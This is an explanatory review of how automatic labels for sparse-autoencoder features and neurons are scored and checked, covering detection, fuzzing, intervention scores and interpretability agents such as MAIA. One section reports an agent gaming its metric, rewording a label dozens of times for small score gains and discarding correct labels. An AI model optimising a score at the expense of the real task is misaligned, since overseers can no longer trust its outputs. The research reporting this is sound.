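Generation, which SAEExplainer's training relied on, scores a label by the share of texts written from it that activate the feature. Labels that are too broad tend to score poorly. He and colleagues describe a feature that fires on "Hates" in film titles. Its stored label was about third-person singular verbs, and texts written from that label failed to activate it. But generation rarely exposes a label that is too narrow. For the feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", every text written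 from a label that mentions only "don't" would activate the feature. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, conclude that generated inputs favor overly specific labels and should not be the only test.

### Intervention scores

All of the scores so far concern when a feature fires. An intervention score measures whether steering with the feature has the effect that the label describes. Paulo and colleagues cut 30 passages off at the first token on which the feature fires and let the subject model write up to eight more tokens, once normally and once with the feature turned up. A judge then reads each continuation, followed by a stock phrase meaning that the passage contains an amplified amount of something, and the script records how likely the judge finds the label as the next words:

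$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathbb{E}_{i \sim G_I(x)} \log p(E \mid i) - \mathbb{E}_{g \sim G(x)} \log p(E \mid g)\right]$$

$G_I(x)$ stands for the steered continuations of passage $x$ and $G(x)$ for the normal ones. A positive score means that steering made the label describe the text better. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test is a simpler version of the same idea.

To compare features fairly, the team adjusted the steering strength until each feature changed the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount. SAE features then scored higher than random directions, and real labels scored higher than shuffled ones. Features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average. One feature scored only 0.6 on detection, but turning it up made the model write words related to reputation.

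A high intervention score is evidence of what happens when someone turns the feature up. It doesn't show that the feature has this effect at its ordinary strength, or that the model depends on the feature.

### Why balanced tests hide false alarms

A hypothetical judge is right about 95% of the firing passages and 95% of the non-firing ones. If the feature fires in 1% of 10,000 passages, the judge correctly flags 95 of the 100 firing passages, but it also flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495. The feature fires in only 16% of the 590 passages the judge flags.

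Most tests use roughly equal numbers of firing and non-firing passages, and there the same judge looks excellent:

| | Balanced test (100 firing, 100 not) | Natural text (100 firing, 9,900 not) |
|---|---|---|
| Firing passages flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Non-firing passages flagged | 5 | 495 |
| Precision: share of flagged passages that fire | 95% | 16% |
| Recall: share of firing passages flagged | 95% | 95% |
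| Balanced accuracy | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| F1 | 0.95 | 0.28 |

Balanced accuracy is the same in both columns because it averages two rates, neither of which depends on how common firing is. F1 combines precision and recall, and does fall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

F1 has its main advantage over accuracy only when it is computed at the rate at which a feature naturally fires. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) chose F1 over accuracy because features are mostly inactive, but they calculated it on sets of 50 firing and 50 non-firing passages, which removes most of this advantage.

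Nobody has to judge 10,000 passages to correct for this. If a feature fires in a share $p$ of natural passages, and the judge flags a share $r$ of the firing passages and $q$ of the others, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,q}$$

The false-alarm rate $q$ is hard to measure accurately enough. A judge that flags none of 100 non-firing passages could still have a false-alarm rate of about 3%, and with $p = 1\%$ that would mean a precision of only 24%. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) tests each label on four firing and four non-firing passages. A judge with a false-alarm rate of 5% would get all four non-firing passages right 81% of the time. Averaged over 1,000 labels, as in that paper, such a score can still be useful for comparing dictionaries, but it is weak evidence about any single label.

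Oikarinen and colleagues tested how 18 scoring formulas handle labels that are too broad. They started from concepts that matched a neuron well, then made each concept apply to twice as many inputs by adding random ones. A good score should drop after this change. F1 and correlation over a uniform sample dropped for more than 99% of the neurons, but balanced accuracy dropped for only 54%, and correlation over a mix of random inputs and those that activate the neuron most dropped for only 60%. Most of the failures occurred because the neurons rarely fire. In simulations with neurons that fire on more than a tenth of inputs, nearly every formula gave the broader labels lower scores.

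F1 has the opposite weakness, in that it can overrate labels for features that fire almost everywhere. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes an extreme SAE in which 10% of the features fire on more than 90% of inputs. For a feature that fires on 90% of passages, the label "any text" would get an F1 of about 0.95. Balanced accuracy would give it 0.5, the same as random guessing.

### Random text or near misses

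The passages where the feature doesn't fire determine which mistakes a test can find. If they are chosen at random, the judge mostly has to tell the feature's subject from everything else, which is easy. Quirke and colleagues show a feature that got perfect scores with a label about the verb "search" and its variants. One of the passages they print also contains "Search" in a book title, where the feature doesn't fire. Fifty random passages will seldom include such a case, so the label passes even though it's slightly too broad.

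Near misses make the comparison harder. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tests labels against up to 50 passages on which the feature is silent but another feature with a similar direction fires, alongside 50 random ones. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* proposes a score built entirely on such neighbors. For a feature $f$, it takes the $k$ features $g$ whose firing overlaps most with that of $f$, and computes

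$$S_{\text{disc}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g} \Pr\left[J(t^+) > J(t^-)\right]$$

$J(t)$ is the probability that the judge, given the label, assigns to feature $f$ firing on text $t$. The text $t^+$ activates $f$ but not the neighboring feature $g$, and $t^-$ activates $g$ but not $f$. In one public collection, human experts labeled 101 of 722 features "plural nouns". This label may predict very well when each of those features fires, but it would score only about 0.5 when the neighbor is another plural-noun feature. With eight neighbors and four pairs of texts for each, the method takes about 32 times as much computation as detection. The paper doesn't test it with a language-model judge.

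Near misses can't fully replace random text. They are harder than ordinary passages, so the false-alarm rate on them is too high to use in the precision formula. A thorough test needs random passages to estimate how often the label misleads in practice, and near misses to find what the label omits.

### Tests that resemble the evidence

The firing passages can also be too easy. If the explainer and the judge are both given only the strongest activations, the label is never tested on the cases it fails to cover. The narrow label for the "buffer" feature would have passed such a test, but on passages from the whole range of strengths, it scored 0.74 on detection, against 0.93 for the broader label. Paulo and colleagues found more generally that labels written from the strongest examples were better at rejecting non-firing text but recognized fewer of the weaker activations.

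Sometimes a label is tested on some of the passages used to write it. Chen found that a recent version of Delphi draws the explainer's examples and the test examples with the same random seed, so for every feature, the explainer had already seen 10 of the 50 test passages in which the feature fires.

Even without any overlap, scores depend heavily on which passages are drawn. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated the scoring of about 250 features in each of two models, changing one choice at a time. They measured what share of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features, where 1 would mean perfectly repeatable scores. With a new random draw of firing examples, the share for detection was 0.18 in one model and 0.07 in the other, and for simulation it was about zero. The ten features that scored best on one draw did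 not reliably overlap with the ten best on another. Average scores changed much less, so it is safer to use these scores to compare large groups of features than to pick out individual ones, though a small difference between groups may still come from the procedure. In this study, the type of SAE affected scores less than the choice of text, sample, explainer and wording did together.

### One model as explainer and judge

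Paulo and colleagues mostly used Llama 3.1 70B both to write labels and to score them, which is a common arrangement. Checking predictions against real activations gives some protection against mistakes that both copies of the model share, since a scorer that misreads a passage will usually predict wrongly and lower the score. It gives less protection when both copies interpret a phrase in the label in the same unusual way. Suppose a feature fires on apologies in customer-service emails, and the explainer labels it "formal politeness". The scorer may connect this phrase with apologies, because it would have chosen the same words, and predict the activations well. A person would expect the feature to fire on phrases like "Dear Sir", so the label would mislead people despite its high score.

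A shared blind spot is a bigger problem in generation tests, where the model also writes the test passages. If the model overlooked "won't stop" when writing the label, it may also leave it out of the passages.

The judge's ability affects the score too. Paulo and colleagues had three models simulate activations from the same labels, and the median score was 0.26 with Llama 3.1 8B, 0.29 with the 70B version and 0.33 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Feldhus and Kopf object that a high simulation score may reflect the judge's skill at finding patterns more than the label's quality.

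Using a different model as judge is a partial remedy. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, a Qwen model and a Mistral model each write labels and test the other's. This should catch interpretations peculiar to one model, but not habits that both learned from similar training text. Rewording the label also helps, because a label that works because of its meaning should score about the same when paraphrased. In the study by van der Ben and colleagues, detection scores were highly repeatable across paraphrases (0.82 and 0.93), but fuzzing scores were not (0.24 and 0.27). The team advises against relying on fuzzing alone.

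### Which score for which use

Detection is usually enough for browsing a dictionary of features, if the test passages cover the full range of activation strengths. Embedding scores can filter out the worst labels first. A mistake does little harm here, since the reader can look at the passages beside the label. Someone who searches the labels for a specific feature also needs a near-miss test.

Monitoring requires much more, because it uses the feature as an alarm for whatever the label describes, such as deception. If the label is too narrow, the feature also fires on text that isn't deceptive, causing false alarms. If the label is too broad, the feature fails to fire on some deceptive text. An alarm based on the feature in the example would have missed 495 of the 590 flagged passages, if the judge was right that they all fitted the label. A balanced detection score of 0.95 does not reveal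 this problem. Whoever builds the monitor should calculate precision and recall at the natural rate, add near misses, and read some of the disputed passages to see whether the label or the judge is wrong.

For steering, the relevant test is an intervention score, and detection and fuzzing scores are poor substitutes. The intervention score should be measured at the steering strength and on the kind of text that the application will use.

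To test a causal claim, for example that the model uses a certain feature to choose plural verbs, researchers need to switch the feature off in ordinary text and check whether the model gets worse at choosing plural verbs. Quirke and colleagues grouped features by fuzzing score, switched off one group at a time, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. The effect was nearly the same for all but the two groups with very high scores, so across most of the range a better label score did not indicate how much the model relied on a feature. The experiment should also include features with similar labels. If switching off any of a dozen plural-noun features has the same effect, the claim holds for the group but not for the one the researcher picked.

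## How well the labels hold up when people check them

A score measures whether a judge can use a label to predict activations. A person checking the label can also ask whether it is true, whether it leaves out anything important, and whether a reader would understand it. Parkhamchuk and Payne checked 50 Delphi labels this way and rejected 19 (38%). They then ran Delphi's automatic tests on labels written by human experts, which scored clearly worse than the machine's labels. Manual checking and automatic scoring can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about which labels are good.

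### Fifty labels checked by hand

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote the labels through Delphi for features in the layer 20 dictionary of Gemma-2-2B, which contains the "so far" feature. For each of the first 50 features, Parkhamchuk and Payne also had a human label for comparison. They checked Delphi's label against five criteria. It had to account for most of the feature's activations, take no more than two short sentences, fit edge cases and weak activations, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the model's output. A label failed if it missed any of these criteria.

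| Fault | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A long list of tokens that missed a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
| Missed that the feature concerns output | 7 | A description of input text for a feature that anticipates words about applications |
| False | 2 | "Short substrings" for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words listing weekdays and time ranges, for a feature about times in event announcements |

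The 38% failure rate reflects a demanding standard, since only two labels (4%) were plainly false. Many of the other failed labels would be good enough for someone browsing a dictionary of features. The seven labels that missed an effect on output did so because Delphi doesn't show the explainer which tokens a feature promotes.

Fifty labels is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 52% for the overall failure rate, and from about 1% to 13% for false labels alone. Both ranges depend on treating the first 50 features as a random sample, which is reasonable if the features are numbered arbitrarily. Even then, the results apply only to this dictionary. The rate could be quite different for another layer, a larger subject model or a stronger explainer.

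In 2024 EleutherAI reported that labels written by language models were similar to labels written by people. A model's label can still get the boundaries of a concept wrong, even when it has the same general meaning as a human label.

### The experts' lower scores

For each of 27 features, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared a label from Delphi, one from an agent they had built, and one from human interpretability experts. The experts could use all of Neuronpedia's tools, including steering and testing their own prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the automatic labeling and the judging.

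| Label by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Best label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 feature |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 features |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 features |

The summary at the top of their post gives 58% for the experts, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi, but the experts' figure is their detection score and the other two are averages over all three tests. The experts trail by 14 to 16 points on the averages and by 23 to 27 on detection alone, compared with 24 to 26 in the summary.

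The "so far" feature shows that a careful label can score worse than a simpler one. Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's label, which adds "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%, not much better than guessing. Every passage that contains "so far" fits both labels, and few of the passages where the feature is inactive are likely to contain the two added phrases. A judge that applied both labels correctly should therefore have done about equally well with either. Most of the 38-point difference must come from the judge failing to apply the longer label correctly, perhaps because it describes single words within phrases and the judge had to classify whole passages.

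The expert's label for feature 11 lost points for another reason. The expert wrote that the feature "anticipates the next token being related to applications", and this label scored 55%. Delphi's label, which described the input text, scored 85.5%. To use the expert's label, the judge has to find a place where a word about applications could come next, even if the passage continues differently. The judge may have done this as well as anyone could. An intervention score would have been a fairer test, because the label describes what the feature does and detection tests when it fires.

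### Whether the judge or the features are at fault

Parkhamchuk and Payne offer two possible explanations for their results. The judge may penalize accurate labels because their qualifications make them harder to apply. Or the features may have no simple description, so any accurate label has to be complicated. They call the results weak evidence that feature quality is the limiting factor. Their figures allow a rough test of both explanations.

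The experts fell far behind only on detection and fuzzing, where a judge has to work through the label's conditions. On embedding scores, which compare only content and don't need a judge to apply the label as a rule, they were less than two points behind. This suggests that the larger gaps came from the judge. The experts had apparently identified the right subject matter, though an embedding score is too crude to confirm that they drew the boundaries correctly.

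The researchers also grouped the features by how much of their total activation falls on a single token. A feature that fires almost only on one word should be easy to describe, and one that fires on many different words should be harder. These are the average scores over the three tests:

| Share on most common token | Features | Experts | Agent | Delphi | Best label for each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
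| 0.5 or more | 5 | 70.0% | 91.6% | 89.5% | 91.6% |
| 0.2–0.5 | 12 | 70.2% | 83.1% | 87.2% | 89.3% |
| 0.1–0.2 | 5 | 67.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% | 79.0% |
| Below 0.1 | 5 | 59.5% | 74.2% | 76.2% | 76.7% |

Messy features can't easily explain the experts' low scores, because the experts also trail Delphi on the simplest features. The gap is 19.5 points there and 16.7 points on the most diffuse features. Parkhamchuk and Payne write that the gap between methods grows as features become more diffuse, but these averages don't show that. Most of the groups have five features, so small differences mean little, though the experts' disadvantage on the simplest features is large.

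The features seem to limit how well any label can score. The average score for the best available label falls from 91.6% to 76.7% as the activations spread over more tokens. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that the strongest activations often look tidy, while the weaker ones, which make up more than 98% of the total, are much noisier. Scores for short labels also vary widely. "Month names in temporal contexts" scored 95% on detection for one feature, and "function words in narrative text" scored 39% for another. A weak judge could also cause some of the drop from 91.6% to 76.7%, because a correct description of a complicated feature is hard to apply.

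The scores alone can't show whether a label is accurate. The expert's label for Feature 7, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing, although it had seemed accurate in manual tests. Scores that far below 50% mean that the judge chose the wrong answer most of the time, either because it misread the label or because the label was wrong. It is also hard to tell whether the experts' labels were better overall, because the researchers judged them by the same five criteria that the experts wrote them to satisfy.

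Having people use the labels would be an independent test. He et al. ran one for SAEExplainer, the specially trained explainer. Annotators saw a label and two texts with similar content, and had to pick the one that activated the feature. They didn't know which method had produced the label, and the order of the texts was random. They chose correctly more often with SAEExplainer's labels than with those from the methods it was compared with. If people could use Parkhamchuk and Payne's expert labels in the same test but the judge could not, the judge would clearly be the problem.

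Automatic scores sometimes agree with human opinion. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports a user study on vision models in which an automatic score based on image captions reflected how good people thought the explanations were. But the studies that Feldhus and Kopf survey measured human opinion in different ways. People rated whether labels were correct, readable or plausible, or chose which of two they preferred, and a wrong label can do well on any of these except correctness.

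Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* that the usual interpretability scores mix the quality of the feature with that of the label and the scoring procedure. They adapted existing tests to measure how interpretable a feature is without describing it in words, and compared the results with human evaluations. Such a test can show whether a low score comes from the feature or from its label.

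The judge probably accounts for most of the gap between the experts and the machines, while messy features lower the scores of all three. A stronger judge might close much of the gap.

### How the agent chased the score

Parkhamchuk and Payne built their agent to fix the faults they found in Delphi's labels. It could do most of what a person does on Neuronpedia. It could collect passages from every range of activation strength, look at text where the feature did not activate, list the tokens the feature promotes, and steer the model. To test a hypothesis, it could write sentences that should activate the feature, sentences that should not, pairs that differ in only one element, and sentences meant as counterexamples to its current label. It could also score a draft label at any point.

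The agent did better on some of the features that Delphi had got wrong. Delphi had attributed one feature to the preposition "on", but the agent correctly identified that it responds to nouns related to television. The agent also found the pattern of paragraph breaks that Delphi had missed. Its labels were usually shorter and easier to read. When the agent was wrong, it tended to be too specific, whereas Delphi tended to be vague.

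None of this raised the agent's average score above Delphi's, and trying to raise the score often made its work worse. For feature 7, it ran five rounds of experiments on four hypotheses, then reworded the label 45 times in a row to gain about 2%, without collecting new evidence. In several other runs, it found a correct label partway through and later replaced it with a worse one. It rarely used steering, the tool meant for features that concern output, because what it learned from steering didn't improve detection or fuzzing scores.

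A run took between 60,000 and 350,000 tokens, and by the end the agent often ignored what it had found early on. Letting it save notes and reread them before writing the final label consistently helped.

The agent's labels came to resemble Delphi's as the researchers revised the agent's instructions, because the judge gave that style higher scores. The two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.81 across features, though part of this may be because some features are easier for any method to label.

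The researchers then wrote a simple script that tried several labeling strategies for each feature and kept the label that scored highest. It beat both Delphi and the agent. Both methods therefore had room to score higher, which weakens the idea that they had hit a ceiling. The result doesn't show that the script's labels were better, because individual scores vary so much with the choice of test passages that picking the highest of several partly selects for luck. Parkhamchuk and Payne concluded that every approach they tried had drifted toward gaming the scores instead of producing better explanations.

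The agent also cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, which would come to between $6,400 and $28,000 for all 16,384 features in the dictionary. The agent may be worth using on a few important features that one-shot labeling gets wrong, but these results don't justify running it on the whole dictionary.

### High scores that hid errors in GPT-2

Researchers had evidence as early as 2023 that a poor label can still get a high score. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled 300 of OpenAI's GPT-4 labels for GPT-2 XL neurons. They sampled only from labels with a simulation score of at least 0.8, which were among the best in the collection.

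For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the label covers and wrote a sentence containing each one. The researchers tested whether the neuron fired on these sentences. They also searched a large body of text for passages that made the neuron fire, and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the label covered them. When they checked GPT-3.5's sentences by hand, more than 95% were valid.

On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the examples its label covered (precision), and the label covered 50% of the examples on which the neuron fired (recall). The mean F1 was 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with random neurons. So the labels contained real information, but they were wrong too often to rely on. For example, one neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class but not on "Thursday" in a sentence about grocery shopping.

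Two details make the result look somewhat worse than it is. The test counted any positive activation as firing, while GPT-4 had written the labels from the strongest activations. The correlation between F1 and the original score was –0.1, but all 300 labels had high original scores, so a correlation would be hard to detect.

Huang and colleagues also explain how a label can get a perfect score and still be wrong half the time. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's score used ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. The mistake can only show up if "2001" appears in one of the random passages. If a share $n$ of all passages contain it, the chance of that is

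$$1-(1-n)^5 \approx 5n$$

With $n = 0.1\%$, the test would miss the mistake 99.5% of the time. A test that takes its examples from the label would include "2001" in about half of them and find the mistake immediately.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether the labels identified neurons that the model uses. They illustrate the method with the prompt "The year after 2023 is", which the model should complete with 2024. If certain neurons carry the year, setting them to the values they have for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The actual tasks involved verb tenses, capital cities, unit conversion and comparing numbers.

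Selecting neurons by GPT-4's labels worked about as well as selecting them at random. Neurons with labels about numbers did better than random ones, but much worse than neurons selected because their activations followed the relevant words. So some neurons did have a causal role, but the labels were mostly no help in finding them. The effects came from groups of neurons, and the researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer.

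These percentages come from an old explainer labeling single neurons, which are harder to label than SAE features. The problem with the test passages can also arise with newer explainers and SAE features.

### Good scores for random networks

A label can also be accurate without describing anything the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies were entirely random, while others kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the model's input. As a control, the researchers also ran a trained model with each token replaced by new random numbers every time it appeared.

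Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 features drawn from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. In many settings the scores for trained and random networks were nearly the same, while the control stayed close to chance. Detection gave similar results. A high average score therefore doesn't prove that an SAE has found anything the network learned in training.

This seems to happen because many features respond to a single word. Even a random network starts from the same numbers each time a given word appears, so an SAE can find a feature that fires on that word. Such a feature is very easy to label and predict. The researchers also measured how widely each feature's activations were spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained networks, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract ideas, but features in random networks remained tied to one or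 a few tokens.

Some labels made these simple features sound abstract. In one random network, the strongest examples of a feature all involved "Stark", as in Tony Stark, the city of Starkville and a company named Stark Raving Solutions. The explainer described the feature as nouns for individuals or entities "possessing or having authority over something". A reader who saw only this label might think the network had a concept of authority, even though it had learned nothing.

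Other researchers mostly accepted the measurements but disputed what they imply about SAEs. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion of the result, one commenter noted that single-token features are the easiest to score well on, and that all the examples from random networks in the paper's appendix were of this kind. Another blamed the evaluation method and expected features from random networks to be much worse on inspection. The discussion also cites a 2023 Anthropic experiment with a random one-layer model. That experiment also produced single-token features, but the researchers could make little sense of the other features.

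Heap and colleagues largely agree, and don't claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained networks than from random ones. In their largest model, some features of the trained network fired on many different tokens and still had accurate labels. In the random copies, labels generally became less accurate as features fired on a wider range of tokens. An average over all features hides this difference, so it would be fairer to report separate scores for single-token features and more varied ones, alongside the same scores for a random network.

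In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomized parts of the SAE instead. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. GPT-4o-mini's labels for these features averaged 0.88 on a balanced detection test, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. This is weaker evidence against SAEs than the close scores suggest, because training could still account for up to 36% of a direction's squared length. When the team instead froze the part of the SAE that determines when features fire at random values, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

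An experiment by Korznikov and colleagues gives more direct evidence on whether the features are at fault. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four types of SAE to recover the features. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. The team made the features independent of one another, which real ones are not, so the percentages may not carry over to language models. But the experiment shows that an SAE can reproduce activations fairly well and still produce features that don't match the real ones, in which case people would learn little about the network even from accurate labels.

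### Features that fire inconsistently

Some features have a clear theme but don't fire every time it comes up. A feature might fire on many harmful requests but not on others that look just like them. The label "harmful requests" would then be too broad, but there may be no better one, because nothing obvious separates the requests that make the feature fire from those that don't. One known cause is a more specific feature in the same dictionary. For example, a general feature for mathematics can fail to fire on algebra when the dictionary also has a feature for algebra.

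In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how common this is without using labels. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate a feature and had it write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new passages that also activate it. They tested 2,061 features from a dictionary of one million features for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, after removing rare features and those that need a long context.

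Most features did well. Of the 1,347 with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (2%) had 0.2 or less. Parkhamchuk and Payne cite this study as finding that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity, but the study says only that many do, and its figures show a small minority. The true share with poor sensitivity may be higher, since the features removed from the study were probably harder cases.

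To check that the features were at fault and not the new passages, human raters judged 62 passages that had failed to activate a feature and others that had activated it, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the failed passages "indistinguishable" from the feature's usual examples, compared with 83% of the others. Tian and colleagues also found that larger dictionaries were less reliable. Average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85–0.87 with a million.

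These results make it unlikely that inconsistent features caused most of the 19 failures in Parkhamchuk and Payne's sample, although the two studies used different layers and dictionaries. The labels look like a bigger problem. When Tian and colleagues added each feature's automatic label to the prompt in early trials, the new passages became less likely to activate the feature. They attribute this to labels that are too general or imprecise. GPT-4.1-mini apparently identified the pattern better from the examples alone.

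### Types of error and how to find them

Vague wording should count as an error, even though automatic scores rarely single it out. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of OpenAI's labels. They also ask whether the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. A judge has to choose an interpretation to answer, and a person may choose a different one.

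| Error | How it shows itself | Check that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Label too narrow | The feature fires on text that the label doesn't cover, often weakly | Test passages from the full range of activation strengths |
| Label too broad | The feature is silent on text that the label covers | Near misses, and examples written from the label |
| Effect on output missing | Steering changes the text in a way that the label doesn't mention | A list of promoted tokens, then an intervention test |
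| False label | The feature still fires after the supposed cause is gone | Pairs of sentences that differ only in that element |
| Vague or unwieldy label | Readers disagree about which passages fit, or can't apply the label | People use the label to choose between two similar texts |
| Inconsistent feature | The feature fires on some passages and not on others that look the same | New passages modeled on the examples, without a label |
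| Pattern not learned in training | Features from a random network get equally good labels and scores | The same procedure on a random network, with single-token features counted separately |
| No causal role | Changing the activation leaves the model's answer the same | Swapping in activations from another prompt, or switching the feature off |

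## Agents that run experiments on a single neuron or feature

Many faults in a label show up only on text that the explainer never saw, such as a near miss. An interpretability agent can write such text, run it through the subject model and correct the label before anyone reads it. Agents fix some faults this way, but it is hard to say how often because most studies measure the improvement with the same kind of automatic score that guided the agent.

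### From a first guess to a final label

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a feature in layer 0 of a Gemma 2 model that went through the whole process. The agent started with passages that strongly activate the feature and a one-shot label written from such passages, "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". It then proposed rival hypotheses, including that the feature responds to informal French.

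For each hypothesis, the agent writes 12 new prompts on which the feature should fire and 12 similar ones on which it should not, then checks whether the feature fires as predicted. In this case, an English forum post about a broken printer would be a good test, because the feature should fire on it if the one-shot label is right, but not if the feature fires only on French text.

The agent can also steer the model by changing the feature's strength. If turning the feature up makes the model switch to colloquial French, the agent has learned about an effect that activations alone can't show. Steering is optional in this system, and by default it doesn't count toward the ranking of hypotheses.

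A script scores every hypothesis on seven measures, including detection, fuzzing and surprisal, and orders the hypotheses by their average rank across the measures. The agent looks at where the top hypotheses did worst and writes new versions of them. It stops after a fixed number of rounds, such as five, or earlier if the top hypothesis stays the same and the agent finds no new counterexamples.

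All four revised labels for this feature mentioned French, which corrected a serious omission in the one-shot label. The best of them, "Informal French syntax and colloquial expressions in tech troubleshooting contexts", had an average rank of 1.92, while the one-shot label came last of the five with 4.07. The best label may still be too narrow, because all four revisions kept the technical subject and none proposed informal French on any subject. The agent tested whether the subject matters only if the 12 prompts that should not activate the feature included informal French on another subject, such as cooking. A reviewer can check this in the system's logs, which record every prompt, score and intervention.

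For another feature, in layer 4, the process didn't settle on one label. "Coding snippets and equations" ranked first, and the one-shot label, about medical research, ranked second. The revised labels did worse, and one had become "Pharmacology and geometry terms with complex noun phrases and Spanish morphology". The agent reported the feature as polysemantic and listed the competing labels. This is an advantage over one-shot labeling, where the explainer normally returns a single label even when no good one exists.

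### MAIA and neurons with known answers

The first agents of this kind were developed for image models. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, built MAIA on GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images. MAIA wrote short Python programs that ran images through a neuron and returned its activations and copies of the images with the responsible regions highlighted. It also had tools for finding, generating and editing images, a log of results, and a second copy of GPT-4V that described images without access to earlier experiments.

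MAIA could use the image generator to put a bow tie on a pet and on a child, to test whether a neuron's response depended on who was wearing it. The second copy of GPT-4V was a precaution against confirmation bias, since an agent that has already decided a neuron responds to bow ties may see them in an ambiguous image.

Nobody knows the correct label for a real neuron, so the team also built 85 artificial ones from a program that detects objects in images. Some responded to one concept, such as stripes, some to either of two concepts, such as trains or instruments, and some to one concept only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. The team compared MAIA with MILAN, a one-shot labeling model for images, and with human experts who used MAIA's tools. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the true label beside two candidate labels and chose the candidate that matched it better.

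| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| MAIA or MILAN | 73% |
| MAIA or experts | 53% |
| Experts or MILAN | 83% |

The experts labeled only a quarter of the neurons, or about 21, so 53% is effectively a tie. The experts also beat MILAN by more than MAIA did, though perhaps on a different set of neurons. Still, this is better evidence than most later studies of agents provide, because the judges were people who could see the correct answer. The main limitation is that the artificial neurons could represent only simple concepts that the object detector could recognize.

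The team tested how well labels from MAIA, MILAN and human experts predicted the activations of real neurons, using 100 from each of three image models. For each label, GPT-4 wrote seven image prompts that should activate the neuron and seven unrelated ones. The team pooled the prompts from all three sources, and another copy of GPT-4 picked the seven that best fitted each label and the seven that fitted it least. An image generator then made pictures from these prompts to show the neuron. Pooling makes this test harder than an ordinary generation test. If a neuron fires on trains and dogs but its label mentions only trains, a dog prompt from a competing label can end up among the seven that shouldn't activate it. The test can't reveal an omission that all the labels share, however. MAIA's labels did better than MILAN's in all three models and were often about as good as the experts'.

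Another experiment measured whether MAIA's conclusions were useful, without relying on a judge's opinion of the labels. The team trained an image classifier on photos of four dog breeds, each of which usually appeared against its own type of background. In the test photos the backgrounds were switched, so a classifier that relied on them would fail. MAIA examined 50 neurons and chose 22 that seemed to respond to a breed whatever the background. These are the results of retraining the last step of the classifier on different sets of neurons:

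| Neurons used | Accuracy on test photos |
|---|---|
| All 50 | 77.9% |
| 22 at random | 70.5% |
| 23 chosen with MILAN | 78.6% |
| 23 chosen by GPT-4V from fixed images | 69.0% |
| 22 chosen by MAIA | 83.7% |

The last two rows are the most informative because MAIA also ran on GPT-4V, so most of the difference between 69.0% and 83.7% probably came from MAIA's experiments. The result covers only one dataset, but it is a good example of an agent's findings improving something outside the labeling process.

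MAIA's image editor sometimes failed to remove an object, or removed the wrong one, and an agent that doesn't notice the error may conclude that the object is irrelevant. MAIA also drew conclusions from small samples and showed confirmation bias despite the precaution. Rott Shaham and colleagues wrote that MAIA still needed people to catch such mistakes, and that a failure to find a problem didn't mean there was none.

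Later versions use better models. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and can reuse data from its earlier experiments. Small samples remain common, partly by design. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses MAIA to label visual concepts in up to 25 rounds, and a version of its prompt for small local models includes an instruction to prefer experiments with one to three images.

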